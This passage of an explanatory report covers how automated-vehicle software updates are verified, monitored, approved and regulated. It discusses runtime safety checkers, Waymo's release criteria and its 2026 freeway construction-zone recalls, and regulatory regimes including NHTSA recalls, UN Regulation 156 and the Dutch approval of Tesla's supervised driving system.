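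Another approach is to prove the whole program again but reuse the results that took the most computing last time. *Reusing Precisions for Efficient Regression Verification* (Beyer, Löwe and colleagues, 2013) applied this to Linux device drivers, the small programs that operate hardware. One rule concerned locks, which stop two tasks from using the same data at once. The tool begins with a simplified model of the driver that ignores nearly all its variables. If the model contains a path that breaks the rule, the tool checks whether the real program could follow it. If not, the tool adds a fact to the model that excludes the path, such as "the lock is open at this point", and searches again. Finding out which facts matter takes most of the effort, so Beyer and colleagues saved the list of those facts for the next version.

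For one device driver, the first proof took 10 seconds and 24 rounds of adding facts. With those facts saved, the proof for the next version took 3.5 seconds and no extra rounds. Across 1,119 versions of 59 drivers, spanning more than five years of changes, saving the facts made this kind of analysis more than three times faster on average. Saving them helped little when the previous version had broken the rule, because the tool stops at the first violation and so had saved only some of the facts.

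Saving time this way is safer than skipping regression tests. The tool still examines the whole new version, so an outdated fact can waste time but can't produce a false proof. The method suits handwritten code that changes a few lines at a time. It is less clear how much it would help when retraining has changed values throughout a network.

### A simple checker for a complicated planner

If a planner is too complicated to verify and changes every few weeks, engineers can instead verify a runtime monitor. This is a separate, simpler component that checks the planner's proposals as the car drives and can override them. If the monitor stops every dangerous proposal, the car is safe even with a bad planner.

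*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl, Eicher and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail an early version of such a check, called the Supervisor, for a driverless race car. At every time step, the planner produces an intended trajectory and an emergency trajectory that brings the car to a standstill. The Supervisor checks both. If both pass, the car follows the intended trajectory and stores the emergency one. If either fails, the car carries out the emergency trajectory stored at the previous step, which has already passed. The car therefore always has a safe way to stop, as long as it starts with one.

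Checking for collisions alone would not be enough, because a trajectory can miss every obstacle and still ask for more grip than the tyres have. The Supervisor also checks that the trajectory starts where the car actually is, that the car can physically steer and brake as planned, and that it obeys the rules of the race. For distances to other vehicles it uses the formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For grip it combines the acceleration along the path, a, with the sideways acceleration in a curve:

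√(a² + (v² / R)²) ≤ μg

Here v is the speed, R is the radius of the curve, μ measures how well the tyres grip the road, and g is 9.81 m/s². Suppose the car enters a curve of radius 30 metres at 15 m/s while braking at 4 m/s². The sideways acceleration is 15² / 30, or 7.5 m/s², and the combined value is 8.5 m/s². If μ is 0.9, the limit is about 8.8 m/s², so the trajectory passes.

Stahl and colleagues tested the Supervisor on 32 invented critical scenarios, some with deliberate faults such as driving too fast for the available grip. It classified all of them correctly and raised no false alarms on recordings from a real race car. They acknowledged that the test criterion was lenient, because in scenarios with moving vehicles they counted an alarm as correct if it came anywhere within a fairly wide interval.

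The ISO 26262 standard lets a maker meet a strict safety requirement by pairing a component that can't meet it alone with another that can. This would make frequent updates easier, because the planner could change every week while the Supervisor stayed the same, and only the Supervisor would need full verification. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* provides the mathematics for proving that such a combination is safe, including when the car has to pull over. Waymo's cars also have a checking component.

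### When the checker relies on the same eyes

Stahl and colleagues assumed that the Supervisor receives correct information about the scene. On their race track, vehicles could report their own positions by radio. Pedestrians and most cars on public roads don't, so a checker there has to rely on perception. If it uses the same perception as the planner, and that perception misses a cyclist, the checker will approve a path through the space where the cyclist is.

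Even a small error in μ can matter. In the example of the curve, suppose dust on the road means that μ is really 0.8. The limit is then about 7.8, below the 8.5 that the trajectory needs, and the car slides off a path that the checker had approved. Stahl and colleagues suggested always assuming less grip than the car probably has, which keeps the guarantee but makes the car take every curve more slowly than it needs to.

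The checker's proof assumes accurate inputs. When an update changes perception, the proof is still valid, but engineers have to collect new evidence that the inputs are accurate, even if the checker's own code hasn't changed. A second, independent perception system for the checker would help, but it would have to be good enough to drive the car with, and might then be as hard to verify as the first.

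*Certified Control* (2021) proposed a compromise. The main software has to send the checker evidence that its plan is safe, such as the lidar readings that show the lane ahead is clear. The checker only tests whether this evidence is sufficient, which is much simpler than interpreting the scene. This works well for solid objects, since lidar can measure whether the path is clear. It is less clear what evidence could show that a parked yellow vehicle is not a school bus with its lights flashing.

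### When the checker is wrong to step in

An unnecessary emergency stop can cause a crash, for example if a lorry is close behind. Even very rare errors add up, because a checker makes so many decisions. A fleet that drives four million miles a week at an average of 20 mph spends 200,000 hours on the road. If each car's checker tests ten trajectories a second, that is 7.2 billion checks a week. If one check in a million wrongly rejects a trajectory, the fleet makes about 7,200 unnecessary stops a week, or somewhat fewer if several false alarms cause the same stop. Engineers can reduce these stops by making the checker less strict, but it will then miss more of the dangerous trajectories.

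The emergency trajectory ends with the car at a standstill, which is reasonable on a race track, where organisers can stop the race. On a freeway or a railway crossing, standing still may be the most dangerous option. A checker for public roads therefore needs several safe manoeuvres and a way to choose between them, which makes it more complex and harder to verify.

Changing the planner can also change how often the checker intervenes. A new planner might propose more borderline trajectories, so a checker that used to intervene once a month might intervene every day. The checker's proof would still be valid, but passengers would have a much worse ride and the vehicles behind would face many more sudden stops. Engineers therefore have to test each new planner together with the checker, even if the checker is fully verified.

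### A stopped bus and a clear road

A checker prevents only what its rules forbid. In one of the Supervisor's test scenarios, another car overtook and came closer than the RSS distance allowed. The Supervisor rated this as safe, meaning that the race car would not be to blame, because under the race rules the car behind is responsible for any crash. Stahl and colleagues derived their list of checks systematically, by asking what could go wrong wherever the car interacts with something else, such as the road or another vehicle, but they acknowledged that this could not guarantee a complete list.

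Waymo's school bus fault is hard to catch with a checker designed mainly to prevent collisions. A car that slowly passes a stopped school bus on an empty stretch of road keeps its distance from everyone, stays well within the limits of its tires' grip and hits nothing, so the checker doesn't intervene. If a child then runs out from behind the bus, the checker will make the car brake, but possibly too late.

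Placed after prediction and planning, as the Supervisor is, a checker with a rule about school buses could have blocked the car from setting off, whatever had gone wrong in the prediction software. The rule "while the signals of a stopped school bus are active, a car standing in front of it stays there" is short and doesn't depend on predictions. The checker would have needed perception to report the active signals correctly. It would not have helped in January 2026, when a remote assistant told a waiting car that there was no school bus with active signals, if the checker accepted that answer too. Waymo's published description doesn't establish whether its own checking component had a rule like this in August 2025.

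Adding the rule later means changing the checker, the one part that was supposed to stay the same. Engineers then have to verify it again and make sure the new rule doesn't conflict with the old ones. For example, they have to decide what the car should do if it is stopped for a school bus and an ambulance comes up behind it, or a police officer waves it on. Each exception added for cases like these makes the checker a little more like the planner it was meant to check.

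## The decision to release: safety cases, acceptance criteria and staged rollout

When a release candidate is ready for approval, its maker may have regression results, simulated crashes, the record of earlier versions and a verified checker. None of these is conclusive, so someone still has to decide whether to allow the candidate on the road. Makers usually set out the reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

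A safety case needs more than a test report. Suppose a candidate update stayed out of a closed freeway lane in 9,990 of 10,000 simulated encounters. Engineers still have to explain why those encounters resemble real closures, why ten failures are acceptable, and what protects road workers when a car does drive in. The main claim might be that the candidate is acceptably safe on Phoenix freeways at night. Narrower claims support it, for example that the car recognises a closed lane, stays out once it has recognised one, and slows down if it enters by mistake. Engineers attach evidence to each of these claims so that a critic can find the weakest one, which is hard to do from a pass rate alone.

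No single piece of evidence can show that the residual risk (the risk left after all safety measures) is acceptable, so the maker argues this from many pieces of partial evidence that agree. The argument holds only if the methods cover each other's gaps, the maker set its targets before seeing the results, and the people who judge the results are independent enough to say no.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

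The approval method that Favarò and colleagues published for Waymo has twelve criteria. Six apply only to the driving, and some apply to the whole system, including the hardware, the driving and supporting services such as remote assistance and maintenance.

| Applies to | Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, driving and service | System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and carried out the safety measures that follow |
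| | Verification and validation | Which requirements the candidate has not yet passed, and how much risk they carry |
| | Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual behaviour, and whether engineers close the serious ones on time |
| | Field safety | Whether staff watch the fleet for new dangers and act on them, if necessary by suspending service |
| Hardware and driving | Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible outcome of each known bug |
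| Hardware | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm would follow |
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start |
| | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, compared with human drivers |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law, per mile or per encounter |
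| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High-severity assessment | Situations that could injure people badly, and how often engineers still discover new ones |

Several of these criteria concern how thoroughly people did their work rather than how the car drives. A complete hazard analysis is useful evidence, but only about the hazards the analysts thought of.

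The criteria can also conflict, so an engineer who improves one score may make another worse. A car that stops whenever it sees a traffic cone will do well on closed lanes but badly on impeded progress, especially beside fast roads, where Waymo sets separate targets for improper stops. Having both criteria is still sensible, because entering a closed lane and stopping on a freeway are both dangerous.

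Reviewers use driving data from earlier approved versions as well as tests of the candidate, as long as those versions remain "behaviorally relevant". How much they rely on the old data depends on how much the update changes, and they accept that their confidence will vary too. If an update changes how a car weighs cones against other hazards, the old data on crossing junctions may still be relevant, but the old data on driving past cones mostly isn't. Littlewood and colleagues asked an assessor to put a number on this same judgement, as their confidence that a new system is no worse than the old one, but Favarò and colleagues don't quantify it.

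### Combining the signals

Favarò and colleagues give no target values for the criteria. They think industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks after discussing more precisely what to measure. Senior staff weigh the twelve results together without a formula, in what the paper calls a "qualitative aggregation" of residual risk, and no criterion formally outranks the others. One failed indicator seldom leads them to conclude that the risk is unreasonable, although single events have blocked whole deployments.

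There is a good argument for using judgement rather than requiring every release to pass all twelve criteria. If each criterion had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a good release, independently of the others, 46 per cent of good releases would fail at least one (1 − 0.95¹²). Some of those releases would contain safety fixes, so delaying them would also carry a risk. But if a committee can approve a release that missed a target, outsiders need to know how often it does so and why, and Waymo doesn't publish this.

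Using many methods helps most when they miss different faults. Suppose six methods each miss 30 per cent of dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, all six together miss only 0.07 per cent of them. Now suppose every method misses the same 5 per cent, perhaps because nobody at the company has thought of a certain kind of lane closure. The combined methods then miss just over 5 per cent, about 70 times as many as before. Adding a seventh method that also misses those faults would hardly change that.

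Closed freeway lanes are a plausible example of a problem these criteria could miss. If a car drives through a construction zone without hitting anything, the collision count doesn't change. The collision avoidance suite covers conflicts that other road users start, whereas here the Waymo starts it. The problem would have to be caught mainly by checks against the rules of the road, the high-severity assessment or the written requirements, all of which depend on somebody having described the right kind of closure.

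### Who gives approval

Three tiers of Waymo staff take part in the release decision. Each evaluation method has an owner, who runs it, proposes its targets and writes a report on the candidate software. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves or rejects the release and is accountable for the result. Waymo's process requires the same three tiers to settle the targets before each round of evaluation, but nobody outside the company can confirm that they do, because the targets are confidential.

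Waymo's approval process is only partly independent. The people who write the safety case are separate from those who developed the approval methods, and another internal reviewer checks their work for bias. This should catch many errors, because someone who built a test will find it hard to see what it leaves out. But all of them work for Waymo, and the tiers include product and operations staff as well as safety specialists. An employee may find it much harder to delay a service that the whole company is waiting for than to criticise a colleague's method.

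Waymo also uses "safety case" in a slightly unusual way. Its Safety Framework is the set of methods and committees that it applies to each candidate release. Its Safety Case is the argument that applying the framework consistently produces acceptably safe releases, both the first and later ones. This suits software that changes every few weeks, because Waymo doesn't have to write a new argument each time. The argument for any particular update is then that the process is sound and that Waymo followed it. A bad release is evidence against one of those two claims, and a series of similar failures is stronger evidence, because the process is supposed to include learning from the first.

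### Four limits on an approved release

When the Safety Board approves a release, it also decides how the cars may use it. Favarò and colleagues describe four things that it can adjust:

- the operating conditions, for instance by leaving out dense fog;
- the pace of the staged rollout, with extra monitoring in the first phase;
- the total mileage that the fleet may drive;
- how that mileage is spread between cities, since the same software may meet much heavier rain in one than in another.

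The Board can base a mileage limit on an estimated injury rate. For example, if engineers think driving on a new kind of road could cause as many as one injury per million miles, and the Board will accept no more than one every ten weeks, it can cap driving there at 100,000 miles a week. The cap limits the expected number of injuries, but it doesn't make any single encounter safer, such as a Waymo passing a road worker behind a row of cones.

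A staged rollout is poor at revealing rare faults, because the updated cars drive so few miles. It can still limit the damage, and how much depends on how quickly the maker reacts. Suppose an update would cause ten dangerous events a week if the whole fleet had it, and engineers start work on a two-week repair after the second event. If every car has the update, the second event comes after about a day and a half, and another 20 happen during the repair, for a total of 22. If only a tenth of the cars have it, the second event comes after two weeks, and two more happen during the repair, for a total of 4.

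If the engineers could withdraw the release within a day, the totals would be about 3.4 events without the staged rollout and 2.1 with it, a difference of little more than one event. A staged rollout is therefore most valuable when a fault is hard to diagnose and the maker keeps the cars running while looking for the cause.

### Other ways to build the argument

Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, has published the outline of its safety case as a tree of claims. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and the claims under it are that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Aurora tracked how much of the tree it had completed for its first route, between Dallas and Houston, and began driverless runs there in 2025 after completing the tree. This approach is easier to follow than Waymo's holistic judgement.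 But a claim can be marked complete on weak evidence, so the important judgements are made lower in the tree, by whoever marks each claim complete.

UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists many subjects the case must cover. It doesn't set a pass mark for driving, so two makers could both follow it and accept different levels of risk. One of its more useful ideas for frequent updates is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that tests whether a claim in the safety case is still true on the road. If the claim is that cars stay out of closed lanes, every time a car enters one counts as evidence against the claim, even when nobody is hurt.

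In Assurance 2.0, the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask the writers of a safety case to look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each. Waymo's reviewers also look for defeaters. The record is especially useful when software changes. If engineers dismissed a defeater because the planner always gave way to cones, and an update changes the planner's priorities, they can find that defeater in the record and reconsider it. They still have to notice that the update affects it, which is difficult because the effects of a change are hard to trace through learned software.

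### Freeway construction zones in 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Miami in November 2025, according to CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*. The following spring, its cars began driving into lanes and ramps closed for construction. Waymo responded each time, but each of its first three responses did not stop more cars from driving in.

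| Cars that entered closures | Waymo's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars respond to closures | 7 cars entered a closure on 18 May |
| 7 in the Bay Area, on 18 May | Paused freeway service, then installed new software | 8 incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
| 8 incidents from 1 October to 6 November | Narrowed the approved operating conditions on 6 November | 3 cars entered a closed lane on 9 November |
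| 3 on 9 November | Stopped driverless freeway driving in every city | No software remedy by 30 November |

In Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones that road authorities had planned, according to the recall report published by NHTSA. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones marking off a lane because the software prioritized wrongly, failed to detect the zone, or both. A better list of planned closures might have been enough in Phoenix, but it would not necessarily stop a car from driving between two cones to avoid something else.

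Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that in May his Waymo accelerated through a construction zone for roughly 20 seconds, at about 70 mph, with police behind it. He said a Waymo representative came on the line only after the car had left the freeway and pulled over. So Waymo needed to work on slowing the car after a mistaken entry and getting help to it, as well as on keeping it out of construction zones.

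Waymo said its cars safely pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). That is about 380,000 passes over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, during which there were 13 recorded entries, or about one per 29,000 passes. This rate is reassuring about construction zones in general, but it doesn't separate out freeway closures, a much smaller group and the one where the cars were failing. Seven cars failed there in the Bay Area on a single day.

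The Safety Board reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo filed the recall report, covering 3,871 vehicles, on 17 June, and NHTSA recorded no finished remedy in that version. In the amended version of 2 July, however, Waymo said installation had started on 16 June. Every car that could drive without a human had the new software by 29 June.

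The dates of the return to freeways are less clear. Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, four days before it finished installing the update. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) puts the return in July, starting in Phoenix on the 29th. Both accounts could be right if the cars first drove on freeways without the public on board.

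Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents of cars entering closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had changed the approved operating conditions on 6 November to reduce this risk, but the three cars entered a coned-off lane three days later (Shepardson, Reuters, *ウェイモのリコール、通行止め車線への進入11件が理由*).

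California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars that had entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and a Waymo that tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November. If that date is right, they were among the first eight incidents, and the three cars of 9 November were a separate case. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets and on 19 November filed a second recall, 26E086, for 4,488 vehicles.

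### What could have justified the summer return

The June software changed recognition, priorities and speed. Waymo also got better at avoiding planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had driven into a closed area. In theory this is a good design, because if one measure fails another may work.

All three software changes depend on the car's perception. The car can't give a construction zone the right priority unless it has recognised one, and it slows down only if it detects that it may be inside one. If perception missed a closure entirely, all three changes would fail at once. Information about planned closures doesn't depend on the car's perception, but it helps only when road crews close the announced lanes at the announced times.

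Waymo could have gathered quite strong evidence that it had repaired the known failures. Its engineers could have run the new software on the recordings of the 13 entries and checked that it stayed out. They could then have varied the spacing of the cones, the lighting, the signs and the other traffic, and included open lanes that looked closed, so that software that avoided every cone would fail. Next, they could have driven past real closures with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo did not describe such tests in its recall report, though it probably ran some of them.

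Clean driving after the update could not have added much evidence, because only nine days passed between the start of the installation and the first return to freeways. Suppose the whole fleet had spent those nine nights on freeways, with specialists on board, and no car had entered a closure. By the zero-failure bound, this would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above three entries in nine nights, or about 2.3 a week. The actual rate in October and early November was about 1.5 a week, so the fleet could easily have completed such a trial without an entry and still gone on to enter closures at that rate. Waymo would have needed about three months of clean driving at that scale to bring the bound down to one entry a month.

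Even this is optimistic, because entries come in clusters. The 13 entries in spring fell on only three dates, so they were far from independent. Waymo therefore needed many different closures more than many passes.

With good results from the recorded and simulated closures, Waymo could reasonably have defended a limited return, but not a claim that the problem was solved. It might have started in one city, in daylight, with a low cap on mileage, and expanded as the count of different closures grew. If the public service came back first in Phoenix, that fits this approach.

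The autumn incidents don't prove that the June repair failed to do what Waymo designed it to do. According to The Straits Times, Waymo filed the new recall over a somewhat different fault, in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and said that this happens in unusual circumstances. It has not published the cause. The danger to road workers is much the same with either fault. By autumn, Waymo's fleet had also grown, and the company had started freeway service in Austin. There were eight incidents in 37 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in spring, but without knowing how many closures the cars passed, we can't tell whether they had become more or less likely to enter one.

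### What monitoring and restriction achieved

Monitoring worked quickly in the spring. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the day after the five Phoenix entries of 19 April and again the day after the seven in the Bay Area, and both times it restricted freeway driving. In the staged rollout example, a fast reaction like this keeps the total low. It came too late to prevent the entries on the first night, when seven cars had already driven in. Staging the rollout of a particular release may not have helped much either, because Waymo didn't blame a particular software version in the June recall, and the entries it listed began five months after freeway service opened, when the first cautious phase was presumably over.

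The autumn response looks slower. Eight incidents occurred over five weeks before Waymo narrowed the operating conditions, though it may have been investigating for much of that time. Three days after the change, more cars drove into a closed lane. A partial restriction like this depends on knowing where and when the danger will appear, a weakness it shares with Waymo's weather controls for flooded roads. A complete freeway ban reliably keeps driverless cars out of freeway construction zones without that knowledge, but it makes trips slower and leads to more driving on city streets, which have their own risks.

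Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. Its crash rates are far below those of human drivers, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found from federal data that its crashes per million miles are falling. But California's regulator called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of the cars' repeated entries into construction zones. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the regulator also noted that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action and despite an earlier restriction.

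Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, has long argued that a low average crash rate can't excuse driving that would be negligent in a person, or justify shifting risk onto more vulnerable people. Road workers, for example, get no benefit from a passenger's trip, and a fleet could regularly endanger them for months before an injury appeared in its statistics.

Waymo says its process already includes both overall crash rates and correct behaviour in individual events, and Favarò and colleagues want approval to depend on both. A company spokesperson told Engadget (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*) that the November recalls were "standard steps" in validating and refining the technology as it moves into harder environments. A maker that reports its faults and stops the cars is behaving much better than one that doesn't. But including both kinds of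 evidence doesn't determine what to do when they disagree, as they did on freeways. Waymo has not published a target for closed-lane entries, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the cars that returned in the summer had met one.

By 30 November, Waymo had no software remedy for the closed-lane fault, as Rivers reported. It was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Those drives can increase the number of different closures tested before the Safety Board has to decide again.

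## What regulators can check

Waymo's Safety Board meets in private and its targets are confidential, so outsiders depend largely on public authorities to check its decisions. An authority can require approval before release, examining a vehicle or an update while the maker waits for its consent. It can instead audit how the maker develops, tests and records its updates, and leave most individual releases to the maker. Or it can rely on correction after the fact, letting the maker release what it chooses and stepping in if the vehicles turn out to be dangerous.

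An authority's approval or lack of objection shows that an update is sound only if the authority examined the version now on the road, had the data and tools to find a fault in it, and decided independently of the maker. The authority's requirements also have to reflect what people want from the car.

| Place | What the maker must show for an update to driving software | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
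| United States | Nothing in advance, but it must report any safety defect it finds | NHTSA | After it finds the defect |
| European Union | That its update process is sound, and that any change to an approved system still meets the rules | A national approval authority | At regular audits, and before releasing such a change |
| China | That a new or changed automated driving function deserves approval | The industry ministry | Before release |

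### Correction after the fact in the United States

American makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. No federal standard covers how a car drives itself, so a maker can replace the driving software without showing the new version to regulators. In Europe, an authority has to approve a vehicle type in advance, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

NHTSA looks for defects in vehicles already on the road, using complaints, press reports and the crash reports that makers of automated systems have to file. If it suspects a defect, it usually opens a preliminary evaluation to find out what the problem is and how widespread it is. It may then move to a more detailed engineering analysis, which typically comes before any recall. It took this step in March 2026 in an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving that covers about 3.2 million vehicles,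 according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. Makers file most recalls themselves, often under pressure, but NHTSA can also order one. If it later doubts that the remedy worked, it can open a recall query, as it did over Waymo's fix for how its cars behave around school buses.

A regulator's investigation can take years. In 2022 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, and it closed the evaluation in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had replaced the software many times by then.

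Software may still have a safety defect after a regulator closes an investigation into it. NHTSA closed its investigation of Actually Smart Summon, a Tesla feature that moves a parked car by phone, after Tesla had sent out several updates to stop cars from hitting gates and other obstacles. The incidents were infrequent and minor, but CNA reported that NHTSA explicitly did not rule out a safety defect.

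### What NHTSA asked Waymo to hand over

NHTSA's powers are much stronger once an investigation is open. In its information request of 3 December 2025, NHTSA gave Waymo until 20 January to answer twelve questions about school buses. Among other things, it wanted:

- the number of stopped school buses each car had met;
- the software version on the car at every incident, precise enough to distinguish one update from the next;
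- video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it, alongside the path the car was planning and the movements it predicted for others;
- every relevant test, including the measures used, the results and any drafts;
- every relevant design change since March 2020, with the reason for it and the versions before and after, and any change that might follow within 120 days.

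Good answers would fill several gaps in what outsiders know about the school bus case. The number of encounters would let them calculate a failure rate per stopped bus. The predicted movements could show what the August release predicted the buses would do, which Waymo left out of its recall report. The test records could show whether anyone had tried the new prediction method beside a stopped bus before the release.

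Waymo faced penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to answer fully, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. But nearly all the evidence had to come from Waymo, which could ask NHTSA to keep confidential business information from the public. NHTSA did not ask for a copy of the driving software or the simulator, so it could check Waymo's answers for gaps and contradictions but couldn't use them to test the release in its own scenarios.

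### Audited updates under UN rules

UN Regulation No. 156, which took effect in 2021 and applies in the EU, combines an audit with approval. A maker must have a software update management system, which is a documented process for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. An approval authority audits this process and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The car must also protect updates against tampering. If an update fails to install, the car must restore the old version or put itself in a safe state.

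For every update, the maker must work out which vehicles can take it and whether it affects a system that an authority has approved. If no approved system is affected, the maker records this and can release the update. Otherwise, the maker must contact the authority, which may extend the existing approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval.

The regulation also introduced an identification number for approved software, the RXSWIN, in which the X stands for the number of the relevant UN regulation. An inspector can read it from the car and compare it with the approval records. The number changes only when a software change leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars with slightly different software can have the same number.

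A regulator's check is weakest where it relies on the maker's own judgement of what an update affects. A maker required to submit a release like Waymo's of August 2025 would probably have to declare the new prediction method, since predictions affect how the car drives. But if its engineers believed that only the predictions had changed, they might give the regulator evidence about predictions and nothing about the older feature for clearing the way. An examiner who relied on their analysis would then miss the fault too.

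ISO 24089, an international standard published in 2023, gives makers more detailed guidance on organising this work, including what staff and computer systems they need and how to run an update campaign. Neither ISO 24089 nor Regulation 156 defines good driving.

Other rules cover the driving itself. UN Regulation 157 applies to Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may require a person to take over, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 applies to Level 4. According to Nolte and colleagues, both require makers to verify and validate the system and document that it is free of unreasonable risk. Drafts of a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems combine a safety case with an audit of the maker's safety management, tests, and reporting on vehicles in use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for authorisation before use and investigation afterwards. Its standard is that of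 careful and competent human drivers.

China goes furthest in requiring approval of updates. In 2021 its industry ministry barred makers from adding or updating automated driving functions over the air without approval. In 2025 the ministry and the market regulator tightened the rules on registering updates.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which manages speed and distance, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to supervise both. In an investigation that began in 2021, NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. Tesla met NHTSA several times from October 2023 and filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles on 12 December. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

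Tesla's remedy was an update with five parts. It made the attention checks stricter near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways, and just after a driver switched Autopilot on. It also enlarged the warnings on some models and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Before the update, a driver who accidentally nudged the steering wheel could switch off Autosteer while leaving cruise control on, and might not realise that the car was no longer steering. A new setting made the same nudge switch off both, so the car would slow noticeably.

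By 25 April 2024 NHTSA had closed the investigation and opened a recall query. It had learned of crashes in updated cars, and its first tests of the remedy had raised concerns. In a letter to Tesla on 6 May, NHTSA (2024) counted 20 such crashes. In nine, the car hit something in its path, and in six it lost grip on a slippery road. The other five happened after the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer but not cruise control, which was the problem the new setting was supposed to solve. But on cars already sold, that setting was off until the driver turned it on in a menu, and the driver could turn it off again, even while driving.

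NHTSA also tested the remedy at its own research centre. With the driver-monitoring camera covered, the testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. This test is more independent than anything in the Waymo request because government staff tested the updated cars themselves. They could do so because they were able to create the condition on purpose. A fault that appears a few times in millions of miles would be much harder to reproduce.

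The 20 crashes alone don't prove that the update failed, so NHTSA asked for the number of warnings and the weekly miles driven with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. The comparison could still mislead if owners who installed the update promptly were also more careful drivers.

By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the vehicles, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent delivery rate, but it doesn't show whether the update worked, which is what NHTSA had asked nearly two years earlier. NHTSA doesn't seem to have published a conclusion to that query.

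### Tesla's supervised driving software in Europe

In Europe, Tesla had to get approval for its Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), before customers could use it. It applied through the Netherlands, partly under a procedure for technology that doesn't fit the existing rules. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), the applicant must show that such technology is at least as safe as the rules require.

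The examination took about 18 months. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements, and the testing included 1.6 million kilometres on European roads and more than 4,500 track scenarios. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs that the authority carried out itself. RDW also checked how Tesla collected its data and reviewed the company's statistics. It approved the system for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026.

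The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) identified the approved version as 2026.3.6 and noted that Tesla had already announced a newer one. Tesla still had to check any significant update with RDW in advance, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). RDW also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

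By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system, and RDW knew of no "relevant incidents". By the zero-failure bound, the true rate could still be as high as one incident every 8 million kilometres. The distance is also much too short to show the system's effect on deaths.

Other countries were less satisfied. According to an assessment by Finland's Traficom, reported by Just Auto, the software let drivers choose a speed up to 50 per cent above the limit it had detected, which means 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. Traficom was also concerned about overtaking on winding two-way roads and about slippery surfaces. France, Sweden and Germany also objected to the speeding, Paul reported in *Tesla's FSD Push In Europe Hits Another Snag*.

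Tesla agreed in September to a margin of 10 per cent, and RDW approved the changed version in early November (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The highest speed on the same street is now 55. The new version is called Tesla Assisted Driving, which replaces a name that Germany had called misleading. Better testing would not have settled the speed margin, because the software did what Tesla had designed it to do. RDW had accepted that design, but other authorities did not, so the first approval had depended on which authority Tesla asked.

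Twelve EU countries had allowed Tesla's driver-assistance system by late November. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65 per cent of the EU's population, and those twelve have only 28.6 per cent, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). The committee of member states may vote on 15 December. A rejection would also invalidate the national approvals, according to a Reuters report cited in *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026).

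### Whether authorities should approve every update

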